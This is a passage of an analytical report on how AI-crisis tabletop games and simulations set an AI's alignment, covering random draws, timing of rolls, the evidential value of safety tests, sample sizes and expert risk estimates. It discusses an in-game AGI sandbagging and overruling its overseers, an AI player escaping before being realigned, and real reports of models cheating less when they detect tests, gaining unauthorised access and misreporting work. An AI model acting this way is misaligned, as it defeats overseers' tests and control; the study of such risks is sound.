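The two methods below illustrate how a designer could turn these estimates into a draw. Nothing published suggests that the team uses either one, but the methods show how much depends on this step, which might look routine.

The simplest way to choose a goal is to scale the numbers so that they add up to 100% and draw one goal at random. Kokotajlo's first six numbers add up to 260%, so an ordinary pack of 52 cards works if each card stands for five percentage points. Five cards stand for a specified goal, three for an intended goal, fourteen for the distorted version, and ten each for reinforcement, proxies and "other". The AI player draws one card and looks at it. The chance of drawing a specified or intended goal is 8 in 52, or about 15%.

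The designer could instead roll separately for each goal. The AI would have a 25% chance of a specified goal, a 15% chance of an intended goal, a 70% chance of a distorted version, and so on. The chance of getting neither of the first two is 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, so at least one of them appears 36% of the time. The same estimates make a hopeful-looking draw more than twice as common.

But "hopeful-looking" is about right. With separate rolls, an AI that wants to follow its spec nearly always wants something else as well. The chance that a specified or intended goal comes up and none of the other four does is 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 1.4%. Here are the figures for all three forecasters:

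| Chance of each result | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw: a specified or intended goal | 15% | 14% | 32% |
| Separate rolls: at least one of the two | 36% | 34% | 64% |
| Separate rolls: at least one of the two, and nothing else | 1.4% | 0.4% | 6.4% |

Kokotajlo's estimates can give an aligned AI in about one game in three, one in seven or one in seventy, depending on the method and on what the designer counts as aligned.

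Separate rolls seem to fit the forecast better than a single card. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an if-else mixture at 80%. A single card never gives the AI a mixture, while separate rolls give it two or more goals 84% of the time. In 2% of games no goal comes up and the player has to roll again, which is a small nuisance.

Separate rolls also assume that having one goal doesn't change the chance of having another, and the forecast gives no reason to believe this. An AI that reliably does what its developers meant might be more likely to follow the spec too, because a company that succeeded at one would probably have succeeded at the other. At least one of the two goals would appear 25% of the time if every AI with an intended goal also had a specified one, and 40% of the time if the two never occurred together. The estimates are consistent with any figure in that range.

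The AI player then needs to know how the goals combine. The designer could roll again, with an if-else mixture twice as likely as a weighted one, in line with Kokotajlo's 80% and 40%. Somebody also has to write the condition for an if-else mixture, so even a game that draws its goals at random relies on somebody's judgement about the wording. "Follow the spec unless your survival is at stake" and "seek power unless the spec explicitly forbids it" both mix the spec with something worse, but they call for very different play. Adler's instructions already included a condition of this kind.

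### One roll, and somebody's forecast

A random draw lets the designers include the awkward cases between loyalty and rebellion, and they don't have to pretend to know what the AI will want, as they would with a fixed premise. Players who have read *AI 2027* can't assume that the company's best model will be misaligned. Because the roll comes before any discussion, players also can't persuade the facilitator to make the AI more benign.

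Drawing the AI's goals in secret gives the AI player something definite to act on, and lets everyone else discuss afterwards how their decisions would have worked with a different AI. The OpenAI player at The Curve did this fairly easily and concluded that the group had been lucky. It is harder to have that discussion about a facilitator's ruling.

The disadvantage is that most groups play once, so they see only one AI and are likely to remember what it did better than they remember the odds. If a specified or intended goal comes up 15% of the time, there is a 38% chance that none of six groups will encounter one. Other groups would get a kind AI in their only game and come away reassured. A congressional staffer with one free afternoon will learn the range of possibilities only if the facilitator explains it.

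Designers can reduce this problem by having several groups play at once, as two did at The Curve. A designer could give one table an aligned AI and the other a misaligned one, and tell players beforehand only that their AI might be either. Each player would still be uncertain, and the groups could compare their games afterwards without waiting years for the random draws to balance out.

The draw doesn't decide everything. An animal-welfare organisation adapted the exercise in 2025 for leaders of its movement, and the United States and China ended up close to war in every run. The team's own games always include cyberattacks, and a few have ended in a third world war. These conflicts may come from the opening position, in which two rival powers run copies of the same AI.

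The roll also sets only the AI's starting goals. Human players who gain enough time could in principle replace the AI with a better one, which is why the pause mattered so much in the Plan A game. Someone then has to decide, by another roll or a ruling, whether the replacement is aligned, which depends on how difficult alignment is.

The goals on a card are probably also more stable than a real AI's. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI may pursue consistent goals in situations like its training but act unpredictably, though still very competently, in unfamiliar ones. Most situations in a crisis game are unfamiliar. The designer could let the AI player draw a new card when, say, war breaks out or the AI takes over a government, but the human players would then have even less chance of working out the AI's goals.

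The hardest problem is that the odds are a forecast, and forecasters disagree. Lifland rates a specified or intended goal about twice as likely as Larsen does, even though they are colleagues who wrote a scenario together. Their estimates also cover only one particular AI, trained in one particular way. Someone sceptical about AI takeover would give very different odds, as would someone who expects disaster by default. Players won't see that disagreement if the odds stay hidden. The team could publish the odds without spoiling any session, since knowing that 15% of AIs are aligned doesn't reveal which kind is in the game.

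The authors' views may also have changed since April 2025. By July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* said that the team doesn't expect humans to keep effective control of superintelligent AIs if the race continues. In August 2026 Kokotajlo thought alignment was probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox. If the team has updated its table to match, a 2024 session may have ended happily and a 2026 one in a takeover partly because the designers changed their minds.

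This reasoning could become circular. The team's forecast presumably informs the odds, the odds affect how many games end in takeover, and the AI Futures Project lists tabletop exercises among the things that informed its recommendation. If the team treated the number of takeovers across its thirty-odd games as evidence about the real world, it would partly be using its own forecast as evidence for itself. Other findings, such as China's weak bargaining position and players handing their decisions to AIs they didn't understand, don't have this flaw because they weren't determined by a die roll.

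## Alignment revealed late: what players can know before the end

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI player rolls for the AI's goals before play starts, and everyone else may have to wait until the end to learn the result. Players of Intelligence Rising also learn late whether an AI is safe, because nobody rolls for its safety until a team has developed it. In the third round of either game, a player can have an impressive AI that she isn't sure she can trust and a rival close behind her. In the AI Futures Project's exercise she can look for clues to the AI's goals, which are already set, whereas in Intelligence Rising the AI's safety may not have been decided yet.

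In this report, an early roll decides the AI's alignment before play, and the result is kept hidden, while a late roll decides it when somebody deploys the AI or when the game ends.

### Who rolls when

The AI Futures Project's exercise, as Adler describes it, uses an early roll. The Treacherous Turn also fixes the AI's goals before play, but the players know them because they play as the AI.

The AI Launch Game rolls for alignment after the last turn, even if a player secretly launched the winning program many turns earlier. Kokotajlo's StarCraft proposal draws the newcomer's loyalty partway through the game, when the newcomer enters, so the builder can learn nothing about it beforehand.

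Some descriptions leave unclear when the AI's alignment was decided. In the debrief after their early role-plays, Avin and colleagues revealed "any hidden state of the world". The facilitators had evidently settled some facts in advance, but the AI's safety may not have been among them. In the game that ended with experts 25% to 75% confident in a new AGI, the facilitator may have known whether it was safe or may never have needed to decide.

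| Game | When the AI's alignment is settled | Who knows before the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The Treacherous Turn | Before play | All the players |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | Before play | The AI player |
| StarCraft mode (proposal) | When the newcomer enters | The newcomer |
| Intelligence Rising | When a team develops a transformative AI | Nobody, as far as the public rules show |
| The AI Launch Game | After the last turn | Nobody |
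| Early free role-plays | Not stated | Perhaps the facilitator |

Intelligence Rising's public rules specify when the safety check happens, but not whether a team that tests its system beforehand learns anything about how the roll will go.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose the starting odds of misalignment are 50%, and a company can buy a safety test. The test flags 60% of misaligned AIs and, by mistake, 10% of aligned ones. If the game uses an early roll, this is what the test produces on average in 100 games:

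| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Aligned | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Of the 65 AIs with a clean result, 20 are misaligned, which is 31%. Of the 35 flagged, 30 are misaligned, which is 86%. These percentages apply Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Since half of all 100 AIs are misaligned, a clean result is modest evidence that an AI is aligned, and a flag is strong evidence that it is misaligned.

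Now suppose the facilitator instead rolls at deployment, with the same 50% chance, and ignores the test result. The AI is then misaligned half the time whether the test came back clean or raised a flag. The company learned nothing from the test, though it may have spent money and lost a month of its lead to run it.

Suppose that deploying an aligned AI earns the company 10 points, deploying a misaligned one loses it 10, and holding back earns nothing. Without a test, deploying is worth zero on average. With an early roll, the company can test, deploy if the result is clean and hold back if it isn't. In 100 games it deploys 45 aligned AIs and 20 misaligned ones and earns 250 points, or 2.5 per game, which is what the test is worth. With a late roll that doesn't depend on the test, the test is worth nothing. A player who has worked this out will skip testing, and she will look careless to everyone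 else at the table.

Players who don't realize that a late roll makes earlier tests uninformative may learn a false lesson. Suppose an AI takes five tests with these error rates and independent errors. Fewer than 2% of the AIs that pass all five are misaligned if alignment is rolled before the tests, but half are if it is rolled afterward with a 50% chance of misalignment. An official who watched an AI pass all five and then cause a global catastrophe would reasonably conclude that safety tests are a waste of time, when in fact the facilitator had never linked the results to the AI's alignment.

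A late roll can take the tests into account if the facilitator adjusts the odds of misalignment to match the result. When the company tests its AI, the facilitator rolls only for the test result, with a 35% chance of a flag, because that is how often a flag came up in the 100 games. At deployment, the facilitator rolls for misalignment, with a probability of 86% if the test flagged the AI and 31% if it didn't. Over many games, the AI is misaligned 50% of the time, and the players could not distinguish this method from an early roll.

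Results from several tests are easier to combine as odds. The odds of misalignment start at one to one. Each clean result multiplies them by 4/9 (0.4 divided by 0.9), and each flag multiplies them by 6 (0.6 divided by 0.1). A flag and then a clean result give 8 to 3, or 73%. The chance that the next test raises a flag must also be updated, and after one clean result it drops from 35% to 25%. A facilitator with a spreadsheet can manage this, though perhaps not while also refereeing the rest of the game. Updating the odds also doesn't help an AI player, who can't pursue a secret goal that hasn't been drawn yet.

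### The AI that said it was sandbagging

A secondhand story from one of these exercises shows what can happen when alignment is rolled early. The western countries' AGI was aligned, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever the western players tried to bring out the AGI's full abilities, it said it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained, more or less, that the AGI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

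Although the players had reason to worry about an AI that was holding back, its announcement that it was sandbagging may have been evidence that it was aligned. A misaligned AI that was hiding its abilities would probably not say so. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an aligned AI in that position would announce its sandbagging in 10% of games and a misaligned one in only 2%. A player who began with a 50% probability of misalignment should then have lowered it to 17%. Another player could dispute those numbers by arguing that a cunning AI would confess to something small to seem honest, and that argument would have been useful to have during the game.

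This AI's alignment is also open to question. The people in charge of it evidently wanted to use its abilities, and it decided for them that they should wait. A player could reasonably have called that a failure of alignment, even if they could see the AI's card. The story is a single anecdote, retold because it is funny, and it doesn't include the card's wording or how the game ended.

Once the card is revealed, though, the group can check whether it trusted a misaligned AI or, as here, raised a false alarm about an aligned one. The AI player can go back through the rounds and explain each move, and the others can say what they took it to mean. None of this works if a die roll in the last round decides the AI's alignment. If such a roll had made this AI aligned, nobody could call the players' earlier horror a false alarm, because the AI's alignment was still undecided at the time.

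Players would learn more from the debrief if the facilitator had asked everyone, at the end of each round, to write down the probability that the AI was misaligned. In the sandbagging game those estimates presumably rose with every announcement, but a written record would have shown whether anyone's fell. Estimates from thirty sessions could show that a group judged badly, but those from a single game can't, because even well-calibrated people who say 80% should be wrong one time in five.

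Players also need to hear the starting odds of misalignment, because they affect how often an alarm is false. Over 100 games, the test described above would produce 30 correct flags and 5 false ones if the starting odds were 50%. At 10%, it would produce 6 correct flags and 9 false ones, so most alarms would be mistaken. Someone who learned to treat every flag as proof in a game with even odds would be badly prepared for a world where misalignment is rare. Learning from the sandbagging story to relax would also be bad preparation if misalignment is common.

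Outside a game, there is no final reveal of whether the AI was misaligned. If a real AI explained afterwards that it had only been easing the transition, people would have to interpret that explanation like the rest of its behaviour.

### How good should the tests be?

The 60% and 10% are invented too, and nobody can replace them with measured figures. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

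The most direct recent evidence is a dispute over what a clean record proves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment, and if the models can't hide it, not seeing it is good evidence that it isn't there. In terms of the example, Anthropic is claiming that the test's 60% is really much higher.

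METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, drawing only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing.

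When a real company offers reassurance about its AI, it may address what the AI can do and leave open what it wants. A facilitator could give players a similar report, telling them the risk is low this round because the system can't do much yet. The report would go out of date as soon as the company trained a more capable system, which happens within a few months of game time in the AI Futures Project's exercise.

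The right to veto matters as well. Suppose half of all companies run the test from the example, publishing clean results and withholding flags, while the other half don't test at all. A government player who hears nothing from a company should raise the chance of misalignment from 50% to 59%, because some silent companies are withholding flags. Few players will calculate this during the game, but a facilitator can show them in the debrief.

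The size of the detection rate makes a large difference. Here is what one test would tell the players, with starting odds of 50% and false alarms held at 10%:

| Misaligned AIs the test flags | Chance of misalignment after a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 31% | 86% |
| 30% | 44% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |

As the test gets worse, a clean result loses its value faster than a flag does. At 30%, a flag is still a serious warning, but a clean result changes the players' estimate by only six percentage points.

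Recent findings suggest that an AI misbehaves less when it can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave one of Anthropic's models a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. If runs were independent, an inspector who watched ten of them would have a 2% chance of seeing no cheating without the line and a 48% chance with it.

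*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for a recent model, Anthropic found signs that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about which way this changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A game designer can therefore justify making tests weaker as the AI gets stronger, but has to guess how quickly. In "Optimal China", the labs' safety tests missed the AI's power-seeking for a different reason, since they looked for misbehaviour that it wasn't going to commit.

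A fixed detection rate, even a low one, may still make the tests look better than they are, because players can repeat a weak test until the combined results are strong evidence. METR questioned whether the methods would work at all. A designer can put that doubt into the game with a second secret card. With half of the cards, the test catches 90% of misaligned AIs. With the other half, it catches only 10%, the same as the false-alarm rate in both cases. One clean result then leaves a 36% chance of misalignment, and five in a row leave 33%.

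Five clean results make it almost certain that the AI isn't a misaligned one facing a good test. It is then either aligned, which had a 50% chance at the start, or misaligned and facing a useless test, which had a 25% chance. Repeating the test doesn't change the two-to-one odds between those possibilities, so the risk of misalignment never falls below one in three. If the players had instead assumed that each run had a 50% chance of catching a misaligned AI, they would have put the risk at 5%.

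To get below a third, players need a different kind of test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and it discusses the limits of each. A game could sell these as separate cards, each with its own hidden quality. Players would then have to choose between buying a different kind of test and giving in to the temptation to repeat the cheap one.

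Tests can also fail because they miss some of the evidence. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident there, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A facilitator could use this in a game by giving players a clean test result and withdrawing it two rounds later, after the fictional company has relied on it to build a successor model.

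### The case for waiting, and a way to do both

Designers have good reasons to roll for alignment late. The last die in The AI Launch Game is exciting because everybody watches it and nobody at the table, including the designer, knows what it will show. An early roll can also produce a dramatic reveal, but the AI player has known the answer for hours and may have given it away. A facilitator might hesitate before describing a test, or a player might notice that the AI player has started to enjoy the game too much. With a late roll, nobody can leak the answer because nobody knows it yet. The game also needs no AI player, so it can run with one fewer person.

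A late roll can also reflect what the players did. If the AI was already misaligned in the first round, a president who negotiates a shared safety programme in the third seems to be too late to change that AI. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator can base the odds on any treaties, stolen research and years of validation.

When a die roll at the end decides whether the AI is misaligned, somebody still has to describe its behaviour before then. A facilitator who doesn't know the result will probably avoid damning clues, because they might not fit it. A misaligned AI could always have helped for four rounds while biding its time, but an aligned AI that sabotaged its overseers in the second round is much harder to explain. So the players are likely to see four rounds of good behaviour whatever the result, which tells them nothing about whether the AI is aligned. This isn't a problem in games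 where the safety score is the only clue, such as The AI Launch Game.

In games that offer tests, a designer can roll early and still let later safety spending count. Before play, the facilitator secretly rolls a number from 1 to 100 and writes it down. The AI is misaligned whenever that number is at or below the current risk. Say the risk starts at 60% and each point of safety spending lowers it by 10 percentage points. If the secret number is 37, the AI starts out misaligned, but three points of spending lower the risk to 30% and make it aligned.

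At any moment the AI is either aligned or misaligned, so the facilitator can respond to a test consistently. Test results can also guide the company's spending. With the test from the earlier example, a flag in the first round raises the chance of misalignment from 60% to 90%, and three points of spending then bring it down to 45%. After a clean result the chance is 40%, and the same three points bring it down to 20%. So after a flag the company should probably spend more, a connection that was hard to arrange when the roll came last.

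The rule suits a yes-or-no answer better than a card such as Adler's, which gave the AI a priority to act on but no place on a scale. It also assumes that every point of safety spending helps align the AI, when some may only teach it to pass the tests.

The AI player would also need to see the number, which changes how the AI behaves. A player who holds a 37 and watches the risk fall from 60% to 50% and then to 40% knows that one more point will replace the AI's goals with its makers'. The AI therefore has good reason to act before that happens. It might try to escape, or it could advise the chief executive that the company has done enough safety work for this year.

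## How much of the result comes from the rule

A group can test its AI carefully, bargain well and still lose because of a number the designer chose before anyone arrived. A short formula gives the size of this effect. If *m* is the starting odds of misalignment, then

chance of a bad ending = *m* × (share of bad endings when the AI is misaligned) + (1 − *m*) × (share of bad endings when it is aligned).

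The players and the rest of the rules determine how often games with a misaligned AI and games with an aligned one end badly. Suppose the shares are 90% and 20%, since people can start a war without an AI's help. With *m* = 0.3, the chance of a bad ending is 27% + 14% = 41%. With *m* = 0.7, it is 63% + 6% = 69%. An official will presumably be more alarmed to hear 69% than 41%, but the difference comes entirely from the designer's choice of *m*, since the players do exactly the same things in both cases.

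The gap between the two shares determines how much the starting odds matter. Here it is 70 points, so raising *m* by 10 points adds 7 points to the chance of a bad ending. If skilled players could bring the 90% down to 30%, the same change would add only 1 point. The OpenAI player at The Curve, who credited the happy ending entirely to the opening roll, was in effect guessing that the gap is wide. It may be wide in reality too, in which case a realistic game should reflect that. But someone who sees only how the games ended can't tell how much the players affected the result and how much the designer did.

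### Ten sessions of each

Suppose two teams each run ten sessions and publish only the number that ended badly. One team uses *m* = 0.3 and the other *m* = 0.7. On average, the first will report about four bad endings and the second about seven, but the results vary a lot:

| Bad endings in ten sessions | *m* = 0.3 | *m* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 36% | 1% |
| 4 to 6 | 58% | 36% |
| 7 to 10 | 6% | 62% |

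There is a 14% chance that the first team sees at least as many bad endings as the second. A standard significance test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) would detect the difference only about one time in ten. Each team would need about fifty sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The designers of Intelligence Rising took almost four years to run 43 sessions, and the AI Futures Project has run more than thirty. RAND's published findings on the Robot Insurgency come from four runs. If only half of all groups would react a certain way, there is still a 6% chance that all four runs would show that reaction.

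Small samples also make it hard to tell whether anything has improved. Suppose a team rewrites its briefing papers, and players with a misaligned AI then lose 70% of the time instead of 90%. At *m* = 0.7, bad endings fall from 69% to 55%. Keeping the old briefing and lowering *m* to 0.5 would also have cut bad endings to 55%. A team that did a little of both from one year to the next couldn't tell from its endings whether the new briefing had helped.

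### Separating the odds from the play

The easiest remedy is to report results for games with aligned and misaligned AIs separately. Suppose a team runs 50 sessions with *m* = 0.6. The AI is misaligned in 30 of them, and 27 of those end badly. It is aligned in the other 20, and four of those end badly. Overall, 31 of the 50 sessions end badly, or 62%, but that figure is of little use to anyone who disagrees with the 60% chance of misalignment. With the separate rates of 90% and 20%, readers can apply the formula using their own estimate of that chance. A reader who puts it at 10% gets 27%, and one who puts it at 90% gets 83%.

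This makes the result less precise for readers whose odds are far from the designer's, because they rely mostly on the smaller group of games. Four bad endings out of twenty are consistent with a true share of about 6% to 44%. For the reader with the 10% estimate, the answer could therefore be anything from 14% to 48%, even if the 90% is exactly right. Researchers who expect sceptical readers should run more sessions with aligned AIs than they think realistic.

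Reweighting also assumes that players would have behaved the same way under other odds. If they hear at the start that the AI is probably misaligned, they may test everything twice, which makes their results poor evidence of how people would act if they expected AIs to be loyal. The facilitator can reduce this problem by withholding the odds until the debrief. When spending sets the odds, the designer should publish the alignment difficulty and how much each company spent, so that readers can change the difficulty and recalculate. Readers can't reweight the results if the facilitator decided whether the AI was misaligned without writing down any odds.

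To compare whole rules, designers would have to run matched sessions. Two groups with similar experience could start from the same opening, one using a secret die and the other a spending rule. They would play differently because the spending rule gives players a reason to haggle over every safety point. That reaction is part of the rule's effect, but with only a few groups it is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between people.

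Alternatively, the facilitator could stop one game at deployment, save the state of the board and apply several rules to it. If the company has spent three points on safety, the secret die gives a 33% risk, and the two spending rules in the invented deployment example give 30% and 45%. Any difference in the odds must come from the rule, because nothing else changes. But the players made their earlier choices under one rule, so this method can't show what they would have done under the others. A team that wants to know how much its rule matters probably needs both kinds of comparison.

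### What informed people think the odds are

Readers who put in their own odds will get very different answers, because experts disagree about nearly everything that goes into the number. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) collected estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, put it at 99.99%. Elon Musk said about 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, also considers any figure a wild guess, but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

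Paul Christiano's remarks in November 2026 attracted attention partly because he helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, ran the US government's AI Safety Institute and has just joined OpenAI's board. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked how likely AIs were to take over or disempower humanity within six to twelve months. Christiano put the risk at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down much. He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

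In that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he gave a forecast for a longer period. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him calling a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people who want to stop them can't. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wants the labs to stop their work on algorithms right now.

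Larger surveys produce lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of a standing expert panel, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For one by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, which is roughly where many crisis games begin.

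| Who | What the estimate covers | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not given | 99.99% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, at full speed | Three years | About 50% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Musk | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not given | About 20% |
| Median panel expert | AI kills over 10% of people, rapid progress | 2100 | 10% |
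| Median panel expert | The same, slow progress | 2100 | 2% |

Each of these numbers covers a different event over a different period, and none is the probability that a particular AI is misaligned before anyone has tried to stop it. To derive that probability for a rule card, a designer has to assume how often misaligned AIs win. Under the simplifying assumption that only misaligned AIs cause such catastrophes, the panel's 10% for rapid progress implies *m* = 0.11 if a misaligned AI succeeds 90% of the time, but *m* = 0.33 if people usually catch it and it succeeds only 30% of the time.

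If a takeover requires superintelligence, Christiano's 10% risk of takeover and one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year imply a takeover risk of about 30% once superintelligence arrives. If misaligned AIs succeed 90% of the time, *m* is about a third. That is only a rough minimum, because the one-in-three figure assumes that nobody slows down, while the 10% seems to allow for some slowing. Christiano's view of current approaches bears more directly on alignment difficulty. According to Patel's summary of the interview, he thinks no single approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that the AIs themselves will find a solution.

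People even disagree about how to describe today's systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes AIs that write convincing reports of work they haven't done, sometimes to reviewers told to look for that kind of cheating. By that standard, a game set in 2026 should probably have *m* close to 1. But according to Axios, the International AI Safety Report for 2026 judged that current systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. Both can be true, because an AI can cheat on its reports without being able or inclined to take over a government. A designer who writes "misaligned" on the card has to decide which of these the word means before choosing the odds.

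### Why half isn't neutral

If a designer tries to avoid taking sides by giving every possibility an equal chance, the result still depends on how they divide up the possibilities. With two categories, aligned and misaligned, *m* is 0.5, and 55% of endings are bad in the 90% and 20% example. With the six kinds of goal in Kokotajlo's forecast, two of them counted as hopeful, *m* is 0.67 and 67% of endings are bad, although the designer knows no more than before.

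Drawing a new *m* for every session doesn't help either. The formula is a straight line in *m*, so only the average value of *m* affects the share of bad endings over many sessions. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is one half and 55% of games end badly, the same as if the designer had tossed a coin each time.

Averaging the experts makes the figure depend on who was asked. If we take the midpoint of each range and count LeCun as zero, the five estimates that Axios collected average about 30%. Without Yampolskiy, they average 13%. A designer could use the median, which is much steadier, but a group of worried experts could then give any estimate from 20% to 99% without changing it. If the designer leaves the number out, the facilitator has to choose the odds, and another facilitator may choose differently.

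A 50% draw has a practical advantage because it produces roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned AIs, so the share of bad endings for each type doesn't rest on a handful of games. Medical trials often give half their patients a new drug for the same reason, which doesn't imply that half the population takes it. If the designer explains this to the players, 50% is a sensible choice. But it is misleading to report the overall share of bad endings as though the 50% were a forecast of how likely misalignment is.

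### Games that software can replay

A computer can run thousands of games in the time a human group takes to choose roles. It can also play a game twice with the same luck, which no live exercise can do. In the example with *m* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.7, suppose the software uses one random number from 1 to 100 to set the AI's alignment and another to settle the ending, with the same pair of numbers for both versions. The alignment differs only when the first number is from 31 to 70, which is 40% of the time. The ending then differs in 70% of those cases, always in the same direction. There is only a 4% chance that none of ten such pairs shows a difference, whereas the significance test on ten separate sessions of each version missed it about nine times in ten.

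Replaying also makes it easy to see how instructions affect a result. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built a system called Snow Globe in which language models play the characters and referee. In one test, the leaders of two invented countries disputed a province. Each leader was instructed to be either a "dove", which wanted to avoid war no matter what, or a "hawk", which would accept one. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities too much. The rise from 1 to 14 is good evidence that the instructions matter, but it isn't evidence that real leaders of either kind would go to war that often. An AI player's card works in much the same way as these instructions.

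In simulations of the AI race, it is less obvious how alignment is decided. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (Ghiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) describes one in which each of four companies' models plays its own company, so Claude plays Anthropic and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. A run lasts three turns of one year each. Each company takes up to two of seven actions, which include buying computing power, lobbying its government and reducing a rival's influence, but not safety research.

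A panel of three AI judges (Claude, GPT and Gemini) gives each company an alignment score from 0 to 100 for its behaviour that year, and gives the whole world a prosperity score. No die or card determines whether an AI is misaligned. Other panels check proposed actions beforehand and update the two countries' values, moving each by at most five points a year. Because the alignment score is based on conduct, a company whose AI was secretly plotting against it could score well if the plot left no trace in the moves and reasoning that the judges read.

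The company's overall score is a weighted sum of its alignment score and its resource score, which covers computing power, money and influence. Suppose company A has 80 for resources and 40 for alignment, while company B has 50 and 80. If resources count for 70%, A leads by 68 to 59. If they count for 30%, B leads by 71 to 52. Ghiberdic and Zoe L found that the weights heavily influenced outcomes. More weight on resources favoured buying computing power, and more weight on alignment rewarded honest messages and restraint. They suggest adjusting the weights to fit each scenario, which gives the designer about as much control over the result as *m* does elsewhere.

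The models that judge the games also play in them. Claude, GPT and Gemini were on every panel, but DeepSeek's model was not. Claude also showed the largest relative improvement across the test runs. The overlap may not have affected anything, but running the same games with outside judges would be an easy check.

*Game of AGI* is a simulation that runs on a user's guesses and has no players in the usual sense. The user enters the probability that AI turns out safe by default, because developers fix problems as they come up, and the probability that somebody finds a general solution to alignment. The user also enters spending on AI and on its safety, the ideal ratio between them, the number of organisations that will build AGI and the chance that an employee blows the whistle. Each input has a margin of uncertainty. The program samples from these guesses a million times and returns a probability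 of existential catastrophe.

In a simplified version of the calculation, a 20% chance of safety by default and an independent 30% chance of a general solution give a 44% chance that at least one occurs. The program's million samples will reproduce that figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But if the user changes the second guess from 30% to 40%, the answer rises to 52%, a change about eighty times as large as the sampling error. The documentation acknowledges other simplifications. The program treats any corruption among the people who control AGI as an existential catastrophe, and a single controlling organisation as almost certainly corrupt. It also draws probabilities from a bell curve, which doesn't stop at zero, so someone who enters 10% with a standard deviation of 10 points will get a negative probability in about 16% of the draws unless the program corrects for it.

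In Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, five teams of people submit secret actions, and an AI game master decides what happens. There are six rounds of about six months each, from mid-2026 to mid-2028. In the background timeline, which comes from *AI 2027*, the most advanced AI is found to be scheming against its creators in late 2027, roughly the third round. The players can change this trajectory, but the rules don't specify the odds or how much safety work would be enough. So the designer wrote misalignment into the premise, and the AI game master decides whether the players avert it. Luck probably also affects the game, although the rules exclude it, because a language model usually gives somewhat different answers to the same request.

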